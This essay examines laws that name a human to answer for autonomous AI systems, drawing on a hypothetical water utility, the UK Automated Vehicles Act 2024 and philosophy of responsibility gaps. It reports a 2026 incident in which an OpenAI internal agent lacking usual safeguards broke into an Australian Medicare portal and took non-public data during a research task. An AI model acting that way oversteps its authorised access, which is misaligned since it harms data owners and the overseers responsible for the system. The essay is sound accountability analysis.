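# Named human accountability for autonomous systems

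## What it means to name a responsible human

A named-human requirement obliges an organisation to designate an identified person, in advance, as responsible for a system or for some part of its running. The organisation usually keeps its own duties as well. Transport law long relied mostly on an assumption that someone was responsible, because somebody was visibly in charge. Chesterman (2019) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and The Problem of Autonomy* that it generally presumes a driver, pilot or captain; the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle on the road to have a driver. A machine that acts with nobody at the controls does not fit this presumption, so a legislature that still wants a person to answer for the machine has to specify which person, and for what.

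A hypothetical water utility runs its pumps, valves and chemical dosing through 1,200 AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through many steps and use tools without anyone approving each step. One agent manages a pumping station, another a group of valves, and another the chlorine pump at a treatment works. The law requires the utility to name one operations manager who answers for all 1,200. The agents and this law are invented, but automated control systems already run the pumps, valves, chemical dosing and safety shutdowns on which drinking water depends, according to *Drinking Water 2025*, a report by Britain's Drinking Water Inspectorate.

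### Five meanings of "responsible"

One night the chlorine sensor at one of the utility's treatment works reads too low. The agent there raises the dose, which is the correct response to such a reading, and several hundred households receive water with far too much chlorine. Some people need hospital treatment. An inquiry finds that a technician had fitted the sensor properly that afternoon. The supplier's quality manager knew that the whole batch read low and shipped it anyway. The operations manager was at home asleep, and the night supervisor watched the chlorine display, which showed a normal figure throughout because it used the same sensor.

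*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four senses of "responsible", taken from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: causal, role, liability and moral. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosopher Duff isolates another, answerability, which matters most for a rule that names a responsible person.

In the broadest sense, being responsible for a harm means being a cause of it. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, the agent, the quality manager and whoever designed the works with a single sensor are all causes of the poisoning. So is the technician, who is responsible in no other sense.

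A person who holds the role has the tasks and duties that come with a position. The night supervisor's job at that works was to monitor the chlorine, and she did it. One could fairly criticize the job itself. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be practically achievable with the support available, and nobody can detect a faulty sensor from a display that repeats the sensor's error.

The operations manager owes an explanation. In Duff's example, I tell you that I drove into your parked car. You can demand to know how it happened before you decide whether to blame me. I may have a good answer, such as that a child ran into the road or that the steering failed on a car I had maintained conscientiously, but I still have to give it. The manager likewise has to tell the regulator why one sensor governed the dose and what ceiling, if any, applied to it. Unlike the driver, she did nothing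 that night, so her obligation to answer has to rest on her appointment rather than on her own act. Whether an appointment can support that obligation is disputed.

Liability is exposure to a legal sanction or a duty to compensate. If the invented statute makes any supplier of unsafe water pay, whatever care it took, the utility is liable to the households. Some real laws are as strict. Duff cites the offence of causing polluting matter to enter controlled waters. A person is guilty of it even if he did not know, and could not reasonably have known, what he was doing. Duff thinks such convictions are unjust. Liability can also reach someone who contributed nothing to the harm. For example, an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong. *What's my role?* (2024), a related paper on safety-critical AI, makes the same point about vicarious responsibility in general.

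A person normally deserves blame only if they had both control and knowledge. The quality manager knew about the batch and could have stopped the shipment. If nobody at the supplier had known, there might have been no one to blame. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls such a situation a responsibility gap.

One person is usually responsible in several of these five senses, although the example above assigns each sense to a different party. Porter and colleagues describe another invented case, in which a crewless cargo ship loses its link to shore just as the remote operator sees a collision coming. The ship switches to autonomous mode, its software fails to classify the other vessel through salt-crusted cameras, and several of the other vessel's crew die. They do not hold the operator morally responsible for failing to change course, because the operator had a duty to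 do so but no means, though they leave open whether the operator could have raised an alarm. For liability, they assume a successful product claim against the ship's manufacturer. The owner could probably have foreseen the result of maintaining the cameras badly. The statement "X was responsible for the collision" would therefore be true, in some sense, of the operator, the manufacturer or the owner.

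A dosing agent fully fits only the first of the five senses, because it can cause harm. Engineers can also assign it tasks, but no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and Porter and colleagues deny that it is a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise. A much-quoted line is blunter: "A computer can never be held accountable." It concludes that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. People usually attribute the line to a 1979 IBM training document, but the evidence is thin. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces an image of the quotation to a February 2017 Twitter post, which he believes was its first appearance online. The person who posted it gave 1979 internal training as the source, and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several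 times without finding it. The document may still be genuine, since IBM's branch offices apparently produced a good deal of material that nobody archived.

The conclusion does not follow from the premise. A legislature can let a computer decide and designate a human to be accountable for the decision, as named-human requirements do. Accountable here means that the human must explain the decision to someone who can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences.

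### Operator, supervisor, responsible officer

Rules name people in three roles, which differ in how closely the person works with the machine. An *operator* controls or directly watches a machine while it runs. At the utility, this would be someone who sets the chlorine pump by hand at the works. A *supervisor* watches over one or more machines, often remotely, and steps in when needed, which was the job of the woman on the night shift. A *responsible officer* is a manager, such as the operations manager, who is designated to answer for a whole system or function but need not watch it run.

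Official titles do not follow these lines. Ontario's certification rules require the owner of a municipal drinking-water system to designate an "overall responsible operator" with a certificate at least as high as the system's class. That person is closer to a responsible officer than to an operator in the sense used here. The owner must also designate one or more "operators-in-charge", who may set the operating parameters and direct other operators to set them. Washington State's rules put a certified operator "in responsible charge" of a public water system. That operator, or a designee, must be on site or reachable by telephone at all times, and able to start appropriate action within two hours. A dosing agent can change its settings many times in two hours, so this arrangement, though sensible for a burst main, does not replace having someone watch the pump.

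Naming a human being is different from naming a company. The utility in the example can pay compensation, lose its licence and issue an apology, but when a regulator asks why the works had only one sensor, a particular person has to answer. A personal duty need not replace the company's. In Washington, the water supplier remains responsible for compliance whatever its operator does. In Ontario, section 19 of the Safe Drinking Water Act places a personal duty of care on everyone who oversees a municipal system's operating authority or makes decisions about the system on the municipality's behalf. According to an Ontario government guide for councillors, a court may convict such a person whether or not anyone prosecutes the owner, and the maximum penalties include a $4 million fine for a first conviction and imprisonment for five years less a day.

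Section 19 imposes a personal duty on anyone who fits a description, so people have to work out whether it applies to them. The guide tells councillors to consult a legal adviser about this. A designated overall responsible operator doesn't have to work out whether they are responsible, because they have been named.

### Naming someone before anything goes wrong

After a failure, investigators start from the harm and trace its causes backwards. In the chlorine case, they would first reach the night supervisor and the technician, who were closest to the harm but had the least to do with what went wrong. If they investigated further, they would reach the supplier. Whoever they settled on would learn of the responsibility only when accused.

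The operations manager learns of her responsibility on the day she takes the post. She can review the design of the treatment works before it is built, ask why one sensor governs the dose, demand a second, or turn the job down. A person whom an inquiry picks out later can do none of this. Porter and colleagues describe role-responsibility as forward-looking and moral responsibility as backward-looking. A named-human requirement belongs with the first kind, even though its most visible effect, a person in front of an inquiry, comes afterwards.

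Keeping a named person responsible at all times takes administration. In Ontario, when the overall responsible operator is away, a deputy with a certificate one class lower may stand in, but a municipal residential system may rely on that arrangement for no more than 150 days in any twelve months. The log for each shift must record the names of the operators on duty, along with any instruction to depart from normal procedure and who gave it. Each entry must clearly identify its writer, and the owner keeps the entries for at least five years. An inquiry held years after an incident can therefore find out who held which post at the time.

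A drawback of naming someone early is that the person may have had no part in the failure, since the utility chooses its manager before anyone knows what will fail. The appointment guarantees that somebody will explain the failure, but it is not evidence of who was at fault. A court or newspaper that treats it as evidence of fault confuses two of the five senses.

### How autonomous is "autonomous"?

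The need to name a responsible person grows as people gradually withdraw from running a machine. Chesterman distinguishes automated functions such as cruise control, which a driver supervises, from autonomous ones, where the vehicle makes decisions without the driver's input. Burton and colleagues instead describe a spectrum, from systems that recommend an action for a human to take to systems to which people delegate both the decision and its execution. Engineers have drawn up graded scales for decades, which *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The best-known scale today, for cars, runs from level zero to level five. Its important step is from level two, where the driver must watch the road, to level three, where the system watches it and the driver must respond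 when the system requests a takeover.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. This separates autonomy from ability, so a program that can only do arithmetic is highly autonomous if it runs all day unattended, while a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must check with its user before each step. On this definition, autonomy is a design decision. The same dosing software could wait for a human to approve every change or go ahead without approval. Someone at the utility or its supplier chose between the two, and the manager can expect questions about that choice.

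A human can oversee such an agent in three ways, which place very different demands on the person.

Approving each action is the tightest. If each of the 1,200 agents proposes one change every ten minutes, the approver faces 7,200 proposals an hour, or two a second. No one could read them, let alone judge them. Even at gentler rates Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for agents that seek approval. (The "approver" in their own five-level scheme has a lighter job, since the agent comes to the user only with consequential actions and with obstacles it cannot get past alone.)

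Watching and intervening lets the agents act while a person looks for trouble. It depends on the trouble showing up on the screen and the person having time to respond. The night supervisor had plenty of time, but the trouble didn't show up on the screen.

The manager can oversee the agents by setting limits before they act. These might include a maximum dose that no agent can exceed, or a rule that the pump stops whenever two independent sensors disagree. Either could have prevented the poisoning while everyone was asleep. Limits cover only the failures somebody thought of, so the manager has to inspect what the agents have done and revise the limits. This cycle is called *anticipatory oversight*. It is less new than it sounds, because Ontario's operators-in-charge already have authority to set operating parameters.

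A rule written for human decisions can require something different when machines make the decisions. *General Requirements Applying to Water Suppliers and Water Systems*, part of the Oregon Administrative Rules, requires the operator in direct responsible charge to be available whenever decisions are made on treatment, quality or quantity that may affect public health. If people make those decisions, the operator has to be available only during certain hours of the working day, but if agents adjust the dose every ten minutes, the operator has to be available at all hours of every day, which no single person can do.

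### Four questions to put to any such rule

1. **Who is named?** An operator, a supervisor or a responsible officer, and is it one person or several? Under the Maine Drinking Water Program's *Public Water System Operator Requirements*, for instance, a system may designate several responsible persons but must identify one of them as the primary operator and the regulator's contact.
2. **For what?** For a task, a shift or the whole system; and in which of the five senses?
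3. **With what power to stop or change the system?** An off-switch is one power. Authority to alter the limits, or to refuse to put a design into service, is a larger one.
4. **Over how many machines?**

Washington's list of duties covers the first three well but gives no figure for the fourth. It identifies a certified operator designated by the supplier, describes the work (monitoring, maintenance, records, emergencies), and gives that person the duty of making repairs or directing others to make them.

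The invented statute does worse. It settles the first and fourth questions by identifying the operations manager and making her answer for 1,200 agents. But "answer for" could mean either that she must explain a poisoning or that she can go to prison for one, and the statute gives her no right to insist on the second sensor.

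## Answerability: oversight so that someone can be questioned

Suppose a court reads the invented statute in its milder sense, so that the operations manager has to explain a poisoning but cannot go to prison for one. An explanation does not take chlorine out of anyone's water, but the regulator can do little else well without it. It cannot tell whether the utility deliberately relied on a single sensor or failed to think about it, so it does not know whom to criticize or what to order the utility to change.

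### Accountability as a relation

The sense of "accountable" used so far follows the definition by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). In his definition, an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or the actor's own superior. The forum can question the actor and judge the account, and the actor may face consequences. In the chlorine case, the operations manager is the actor and the water regulator is the forum. The manager explains why one sensor governed the dose. The regulator asks whether anyone priced a second one, decides that the design was poor, and orders the utility to fit another at every works.

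This definition excludes several things that people mistake for accountability. A utility that publishes all its sensor readings is transparent, but nobody has to study the readings or answer questions about them, and Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability rather than a form of it. A manager who reads a statement to the regulator and leaves without taking questions has only given a briefing. The word "may" in the definition means that consequences must be possible but need not follow. They can also be informal, and Bovens counts having to give an account in front of television cameras as one.

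Answerability, the duty to give reasons, which Duff treats separately, is the core of this relation because judgement and punishment depend on it. A regulator that judges without hearing the reasons is guessing, and a fine without a hearing may teach the utility only how much an accident costs. Answerability does not depend on either, since an investigator can question people to find out what happened and then punish nobody.

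### From failures to a person

The argument for making a person answer runs like this:

1. Autonomous systems will sometimes fail.
2. After a failure, people need an explanation, both to prevent a repeat and to put things right for those it hurt.
3. Neither the machine nor its logs can explain the choices that people made about it.
4. A company that picks its own spokesperson can send somebody who knows nothing about those choices.
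5. So the law should ensure that outsiders can identify a person who knows the system, and that this person has to answer.

Some of these systems will almost certainly fail. If each of the utility's 1,200 agents makes one serious mistake in ten years, which would be a good record for a human, the utility still has 120 serious mistakes a year, or about one every three days. Lawmakers who permit autonomous machines accept that some failures will happen. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a self-driving vehicle travels "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

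The claim about explanations is too strong. Under a strict liability rule, a household can collect compensation by proving that the water made someone ill, even if nobody explains what went wrong. But preventing another accident does require an explanation. If the utility replaces the faulty sensor without learning that the whole batch reads low, the next treatment works will have the same accident.

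The need to learn from an incident is a reason to question the people involved, but it doesn't by itself justify punishing them. The Explanatory Notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* distinguish two kinds of inquiry after an incident. The regulator looks at how and why a vehicle broke a traffic rule and whether to impose a sanction. Statutory inspectors investigate separately to reduce future risk. They publish non-binding recommendations and do not establish blame.

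Engineers may object that good logs make a human witness unnecessary. A manager may forget what happened, or withhold details to protect a career or on a lawyer's advice. To find out what a machine did, I would rely on the log over the manager, and so would most investigators.

The utility's log would record the sensor reading, the dose and the time to the second, but not why the utility had accepted a design with one sensor. Minutes and emails might include the reasons, but only those that somebody chose to write down, and a reader cannot ask follow-up questions.

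Somebody also has to read the logs. In October 2026 OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to search some 50 petabytes of data for incidents in which its agents might have done things nobody intended. The search cost more than US$500,000 a day, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. People decide whether to run such a search, when to start it and what to look for, and they should be open to questioning about those decisions.

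An AI agent complicates the matter slightly because it can answer questions, and its answers may be useful evidence about what it did. But the agent took no part in the decision to put it in charge of a chlorine pump, and a regulator has no way to penalize it for a misleading reply.

A company might plausibly send a witness who knows nothing. Its lawyers may even prefer one, since such a person cannot accidentally reveal anything. One way to prevent this is to name someone in advance. Another is for a legislature to let the questioner choose the witness after the event, and Britain's Act also does this.

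The premises therefore show that outsiders need to be able to reach a person who knows the system and make that person answer, which is a little weaker than requiring a named human. Naming the person beforehand is a practical way to ensure this. A regulator may not know whom to ask in a company of several thousand people, and the engineer who chose the single sensor may have left years ago. If one manager is responsible for answering, she has reason to get the engineer's explanation before the engineer leaves.

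Someone with no control over a system can still give a useful explanation of it. The engineer who designed a treatment works may have had no control over it for a decade and still be the best person to explain it. But a promise that a failure won't happen again is worth only as much as the speaker's power to prevent it, so a regulator that wants an assurance needs to hear from somebody with authority over the system. It also helps if the person who answers has access to the system's records.

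### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain's Act puts this argument into law. Every authorised self-driving vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically a company, that is generally responsible for ensuring that the vehicle still drives itself safely and legally. A vehicle that travels with no responsible person inside also needs a licensed operator, which must detect and respond to problems on the journey. The Act calls both "regulated bodies". Here, "the company" means either one.

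Under section 15, regulations may require the company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it gives, or must give, to the Secretary of State. Nobody can become the nominee without consenting, and the regulations must also specify when a nomination ends. According to the Explanatory Notes, the company "must" appoint such a manager, but section 15 only permits ministers to make regulations requiring one.

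The nominee answers for the information the company gives the regulator, not for how its cars drive. She commits no offence merely by holding the post when one of the cars runs a red light, but she may have committed one if the company hides from the regulator that its cars run red lights. This division makes sense because the regulator can find out little alone. According to the Notes, it relies heavily on what companies tell it, both in the safety case (the company's argument, with evidence, that its vehicle is safe) and afterwards. The Law Commissions, which recommended the scheme, had found that existing offences such as fraud and corporate manslaughter left gaps.

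Under sections 18 to 20, the Secretary of State can send the company an interview notice, which requires it to provide an individual to answer questions at a set time, either in person at a set place or on a video call. The notice must describe the subject of the questions in general terms, and it may name a particular person or describe a class of people. Anyone who does or used to do paid work for the company qualifies, even if they have no other connection with the United Kingdom. The company must also take all reasonable steps to enable the person to answer the questions, so sending an uninformed executive is not enough.

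A person who is identified in the notice and knows of it commits an offence if she fails to attend or refuses to answer without reasonable excuse, or if she knowingly or recklessly gives an answer that is materially false or misleading. If the notice asks only for "an engineer who worked on the braking software", the company must produce one, and no engineer commits these offences by failing to attend.

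A serious objection to answerability in general is that people who fear punishment conceal things. An engineer who expects her words to be used in a prosecution will say as little as she can. Section 22 partly addresses this. If prosecutors later charge her with a crime, they generally may not use what she told the regulator in response to a notice, or ask about it, unless she raises it herself.

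The protection has large gaps. It does not cover charges of perjury or the Act's own offences of refusing to answer, misleading the regulator or withholding safety information. Those are the offences for which a nominee can be liable, so section 22 helps her least where she is most exposed. The Secretary of State may also use an engineer's answers when investigating her employer, and section 22 does not protect her from the employer's resentment. A frightened witness has more to gain from the inspectors' no-blame investigations, which is a good reason to keep them separate from the regulator's.

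The Act sets penalties for those who conceal anyway. The figures below are the longest prison terms after a conviction on indictment, which means in a higher court. The court may impose a fine instead of a prison term, or impose both.

| Section | Conduct | Longest term |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Failing to comply with a notice, refusing to answer, giving false or misleading answers, or destroying information to frustrate a notice | 2 years |
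| 24 | Giving the regulator false or misleading safety information, withholding it, or destroying it to keep it from the regulator | 5 years |
| 25 | Committing a section 24 offence that hid a heightened risk, when an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone | 14 years |

An invented case shows how the sections fit together. In March, a company's engineers discover that its cars sometimes drive through temporary traffic lights at roadworks. Regulations require the company to report this, but it does not. In June, one of the cars goes through such a light and kills a road worker. The company has broken section 24 by withholding safety information. Since a report would have revealed a heightened risk of this kind of crash, the company has probably also committed the aggravated offence in section 25.

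Under section 26, if the company commits an offence under section 20 or 24 concerning information for which she is the nominee, she commits it too. The prosecution need not show that she knew about the traffic lights. She has a defence if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the company's offence. She might show that she had set up a weekly check of the engineers' fault reports and that someone had falsified them.

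The company has its own due-diligence defence, but section 26 requires the court to ignore it when deciding whether the nominee is guilty. A company could therefore avoid conviction because its reporting system was sound, while its nominee is convicted because she did not use it.

 

Section 26 does not mention the fourteen-year offence. But section 25 applies to anyone who has committed the underlying offence of withholding safety information or giving false safety information, and section 26 makes the nominee such a person, so on that reading she could face the longer term too.

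Section 27 is more lenient toward senior managers. A manager who plays a significant role in deciding how the company runs the relevant activities is guilty of the company's offence only if they consented to it or connived in it. A director who tells the engineers to leave the traffic lights out of the report meets that test, but one who never asked about traffic lights does not, and doesn't have to prove anything in their defence.

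Sections 15 to 27 give the nominee no express right to see the company's data or overrule its engineers. Because she must consent to the appointment, she can refuse it unless the company grants her both rights.

These arrangements are largely untested. The Act received Royal Assent on 20 May 2024, but ministers are bringing its main provisions into force in stages, and section 15 has no effect on a company until ministers make regulations under it. They cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles takes effect. In June 2025 the Department for Transport said it aimed to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, the nominee role does not yet operate in practice, and no court has had to decide how much diligence is enough.

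### The Medicare portal

Australia had no comparable law for AI agents in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had been given the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

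Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what followed the breach through almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its address for security tips from the public. Staff began dealing with the email about a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office heard of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

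Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the obvious person to question. In early September, when OpenAI already had the incident on file, he met Australia's deputy prime minister in California to discuss working together. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that meeting and a later conversation in New York, in which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach with Altman. The public did not hear what Altman told him.

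OpenAI chose who would answer for it when a joint parliamentary committee on AI held a public hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, Altman declined to appear and the company sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer. The News International's *Australia summons OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs after rogue AI agent breach* (2026) had reported a formal summons to Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. But it described a Senate inquiry in Canberra, not a joint committee hearing in Sydney, so its account of a summons deserves little weight.

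Kwon apologized and then took questions. When asked about the delay, he told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that, when asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers, he said "people were thinking about this as a technical situation" and had looked for technical counterparts. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email.

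No log of the agent's actions could have supplied these explanations, but they lack detail. Four weeks passed between 12 August and the email, and the press accounts do not record Kwon saying who decided to wait, or who let an agent without the usual safeguards reach the open internet. He spoke of "we" and "people". Under a law on the British model, a regulator could have summoned those people by name.

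Anthropic, by comparison, sent its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, who appeared by video link with the company's special envoy. Orr could describe a search of hundreds of millions of transcripts that found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. His job was easier because he had no breach to explain, but he was speaking about his own field.

A security engineer might have explained the June breach better than Kwon, but could hardly have made commitments on OpenAI's behalf, as Kwon's seniority allowed him to do. He told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected parties even before it fully understood an incident. He also said that it monitored models in real time during training tests, with an alarm if they used the internet in ways they shouldn't. OpenAI had already followed the new notification practice once, when it alerted the New South Wales government to another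 hack within 48 hours.

The hearing was a mild form of accountability by Bovens's definition. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the breach "utterly unacceptable", and Kwon admitted that the company's response had not been good enough. The immediate consequence was a public apology on video. Outside the hearing room, Kwon made a statement to reporters but took no questions.

The effect of the questioning is harder to determine. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would send Kwon, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026), and it had put its new monitoring in place before he spoke. The prospect of the hearing may have made the company act sooner, but so may the government's anger and a lot of bad press.

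On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review carried out by federal agencies, not the committee. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a planned new regulator will be able to penalise companies that do not rapidly report cyber incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The government will also consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their AI models. It has not released the full review and plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

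At the hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to tell anyone about such a breach, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Without that duty, a nominee on the British model would have faced little risk of liability for staying silent in August, because she could be liable only if a rule required the company to report. The reported Australian proposals place their duties on companies and mention no nominated individual.

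The most precise evidence about the delay came out on 23 November, when a minister tabled the emails and text messages at a senator's request. They supplied the date of 12 August and showed how slowly the warning was handled inside the Australian government, which no witness from OpenAI could have explained. If the committee had had those papers on 6 October, it could have asked Kwon what his company was doing in each of the four weeks before it sent the email.

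## Whether a person can be made responsible by appointment

The operations manager's duty to answer comes from her appointment, and some philosophers doubt that an appointment can create such a duty. The chlorine case is too easy a test of whether it can, because somebody could have asked for a second sensor.

Suppose that this time she has done her job well. Every treatment works has two sensors, no agent can exceed fixed limits on dose, pressure or pump speed, and she reads the logs every Monday. The agents keep learning while they run. One Tuesday the agent at a pumping station learns that starting its pumps in short bursts saves electricity. Every burst is within the limits. By Thursday the rhythm of the bursts has set the water in one long main surging back and forth, and whenever the pressure drops, a little dirty groundwater seeps in through an old joint. Sixty people fall ill. Suppose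 also that no test could have revealed the danger, though an engineer might dispute the details. The agent began using short bursts only after the utility had tested it, and the contamination happened between two inspections.

The invented statute makes the manager responsible for this. It is not obvious that a statute can.

### The argument that nobody is responsible

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the classic argument that nobody is responsible for what a machine does if it changes its own rules while it runs. He starts from the ordinary practice of holding the operator responsible when a machine behaves as its manual describes, and the manufacturer when it does not. The manual gives the operator control over the machine by telling her what it will do. No manual can do this for a machine that rewrites its own rules.

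1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Over some of the things that learning machines do, nobody has enough control or knowledge.
3. So nobody is responsible for those things.

One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at great expense. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. More careful engineering would not have prevented it either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias therefore regards them as a feature of such systems rather than a defect.

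Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017) quotes a passage in which Sparrow considers blaming the officer who orders a weapon's use. He objects that the officer would sometimes be "entirely responsible for actions over which they had no control". Nobody can sensibly blame the weapon either, since it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow thinks that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each killing, and he concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias, by contrast, thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines.

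Sparrow's argument covers fewer machines than Matthias's. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) point out in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* that it applies only to robots that choose their own ends but feel nothing. The pumping agent chose a method of saving electricity, not an end, so Matthias's argument, rather than Sparrow's, casts doubt on whether the manager can be made responsible by appointment.

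In a responsibility gap, nobody is responsible, which is different from a case where the responsible people are hard to identify. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates the difference with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was in working out how much responsibility each of them had. If Matthias is right about the pumping station, no inquiry into that case could find a responsible person, however long it lasted.

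### A remedy or a fiction

A named-human requirement can seem like the obvious remedy when nobody is responsible for an autonomous system, because the law can appoint someone. It can also seem like a fiction, because a legislature can declare a manager responsible for automated pumps without giving her any more control over them.

In a footnote, Matthias dismissed one version of the remedy for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. The proposal was that a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He replied that if an expert were available for every machine, nobody would need the machine. This is a good argument against requiring someone to approve each action, but it does not apply to a responsible officer, who approves no individual action. The objection to appointing her is that she is held responsible for things she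 never saw.

Matthias mentions two meanings of "responsible." It can mean that a person should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is a proper target of reactions such as resentment and praise. He requires control and knowledge for both. These conditions are plausible for blame, but much less so for owing an explanation. The manager can explain on Friday morning why she chose those limits, even if she could not have prevented what happened on Thursday.

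### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens try to close the responsibility gap by consent. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high military or political standing agrees beforehand to accept responsibility for whatever the robots do, even if nothing else connects her to their actions. In exchange for the prestige of the office, she ties her future to the conduct of a machine. Champagne and Tonkens claim only that somebody can take responsibility if an army uses such weapons, and they do not endorse the weapons themselves. They admit that scapegoating works the same way, but they think informed consent distinguishes the two.

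Suppose the manager had signed such an agreement. Kiener (2022) argues in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* that her signature could not make her blameworthy. Blame implies fault, meaning that someone acted harmfully or wrongly, or failed to do something required, without justification or excuse. If the manager was at fault, people can blame her whether or not she signed, but signing cannot put her at fault, just as nobody becomes a fitting object of hatred by declaring that they deserve it.

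This seems right, and Champagne and Tonkens's comparison with medical consent does not refute it. A patient who agrees to an operation gives up the right to complain if a known risk materialises, but nobody thinks the patient did wrong by suffering the complication. The patient also accepts a risk to himself, whereas the manager's signature concerns harm to sixty people who signed nothing.

People can consent to liability for things outside their control, and often do, for example by guaranteeing a friend's loan. The manager could likewise promise to compensate the households, though she would be unwise to. A legislature can go further and allow her to be punished without fault, as the water pollution offence that Duff criticises already does.

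Kiener thinks it should not. He is writing about military commanders, but his reasons also apply to the utility's manager. Offences that require no fault are normally minor and carry little stigma, and the burden normally falls on whoever gains most from the risk. Making sixty people ill is not minor, and the savings on electricity go to the utility rather than to its manager. Her consent helps only slightly, because she gives it once, when she takes the job, and cannot foresee what harm she will be punishable for. Letting her choose whether to accept responsibility after each accident would give her real control, but she could refuse every time, and the responsibility gap would remain.

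### Owing an answer without fault

Kiener keeps the idea that people can take on responsibility, but by this he means becoming answerable. He argues that a person can make herself answerable by declaring that she is, much as she can bind herself by promising. People who suffer harm want an explanation, and they also want somebody to owe them one, so that they can insist on it or waive it. If a responsibility gap leaves nobody owing them an explanation, they can have this only if someone volunteers to be answerable.

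Not everyone can take responsibility for a machine's harm by offering to answer for it. A stranger who had no part in developing or using the machine would have little to explain, and the victims might reasonably find the offer insulting. But explaining is a far lighter burden than punishment, so Kiener thinks it can fairly be a condition of certain posts. This defends the named-human requirement in its mildest form, in which the named person has to explain the harm but not take punishment for it.

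Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), goes further and argues that someone like the manager may owe an answer even if she never volunteered. Under what he calls *strict moral answerability*, a person owes an answer for a harm, even if she is not at fault, if she caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that type of harm.

His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Drivers are obliged to guard against collisions, and this driver caused one, so the child's parents are entitled to ask him about it. He can answer briefly that he took every care and it happened anyway, but he cannot decently dismiss it as bad luck that has nothing to do with him.

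To explain why, Kiener borrows an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If I have a reason to take my children to the beach today and fail to, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow. The driver had a reason to keep the child safe, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing.

The manager's position is similar. The limits she set allowed the bursts, so she contributed to the illnesses, and her job is to guard against unsafe water. She therefore owes the households an answer, and she has a good one in the tests, the limits and Monday's logs.

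David Shoemaker, another philosopher, would hold neither of them answerable. In his view, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver's judgement was sound. He adds that answerability requires an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what one is doing, and nobody can respond to a danger they cannot foresee. Kiener replies that the driver could respond earlier by checking his brakes and keeping his speed down, since such precautions are a way of responding to the reasons against hurting people.

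The reply fits the manager well, since she had months to take precautions. It will not persuade everyone, and Kiener calls his case for strict answerability an inference to the best explanation rather than a conclusive argument. A sceptic could agree that the driver ought to speak to the parents but call this decency rather than responsibility. A legislature can give the households a right to an answer without settling which term is correct.

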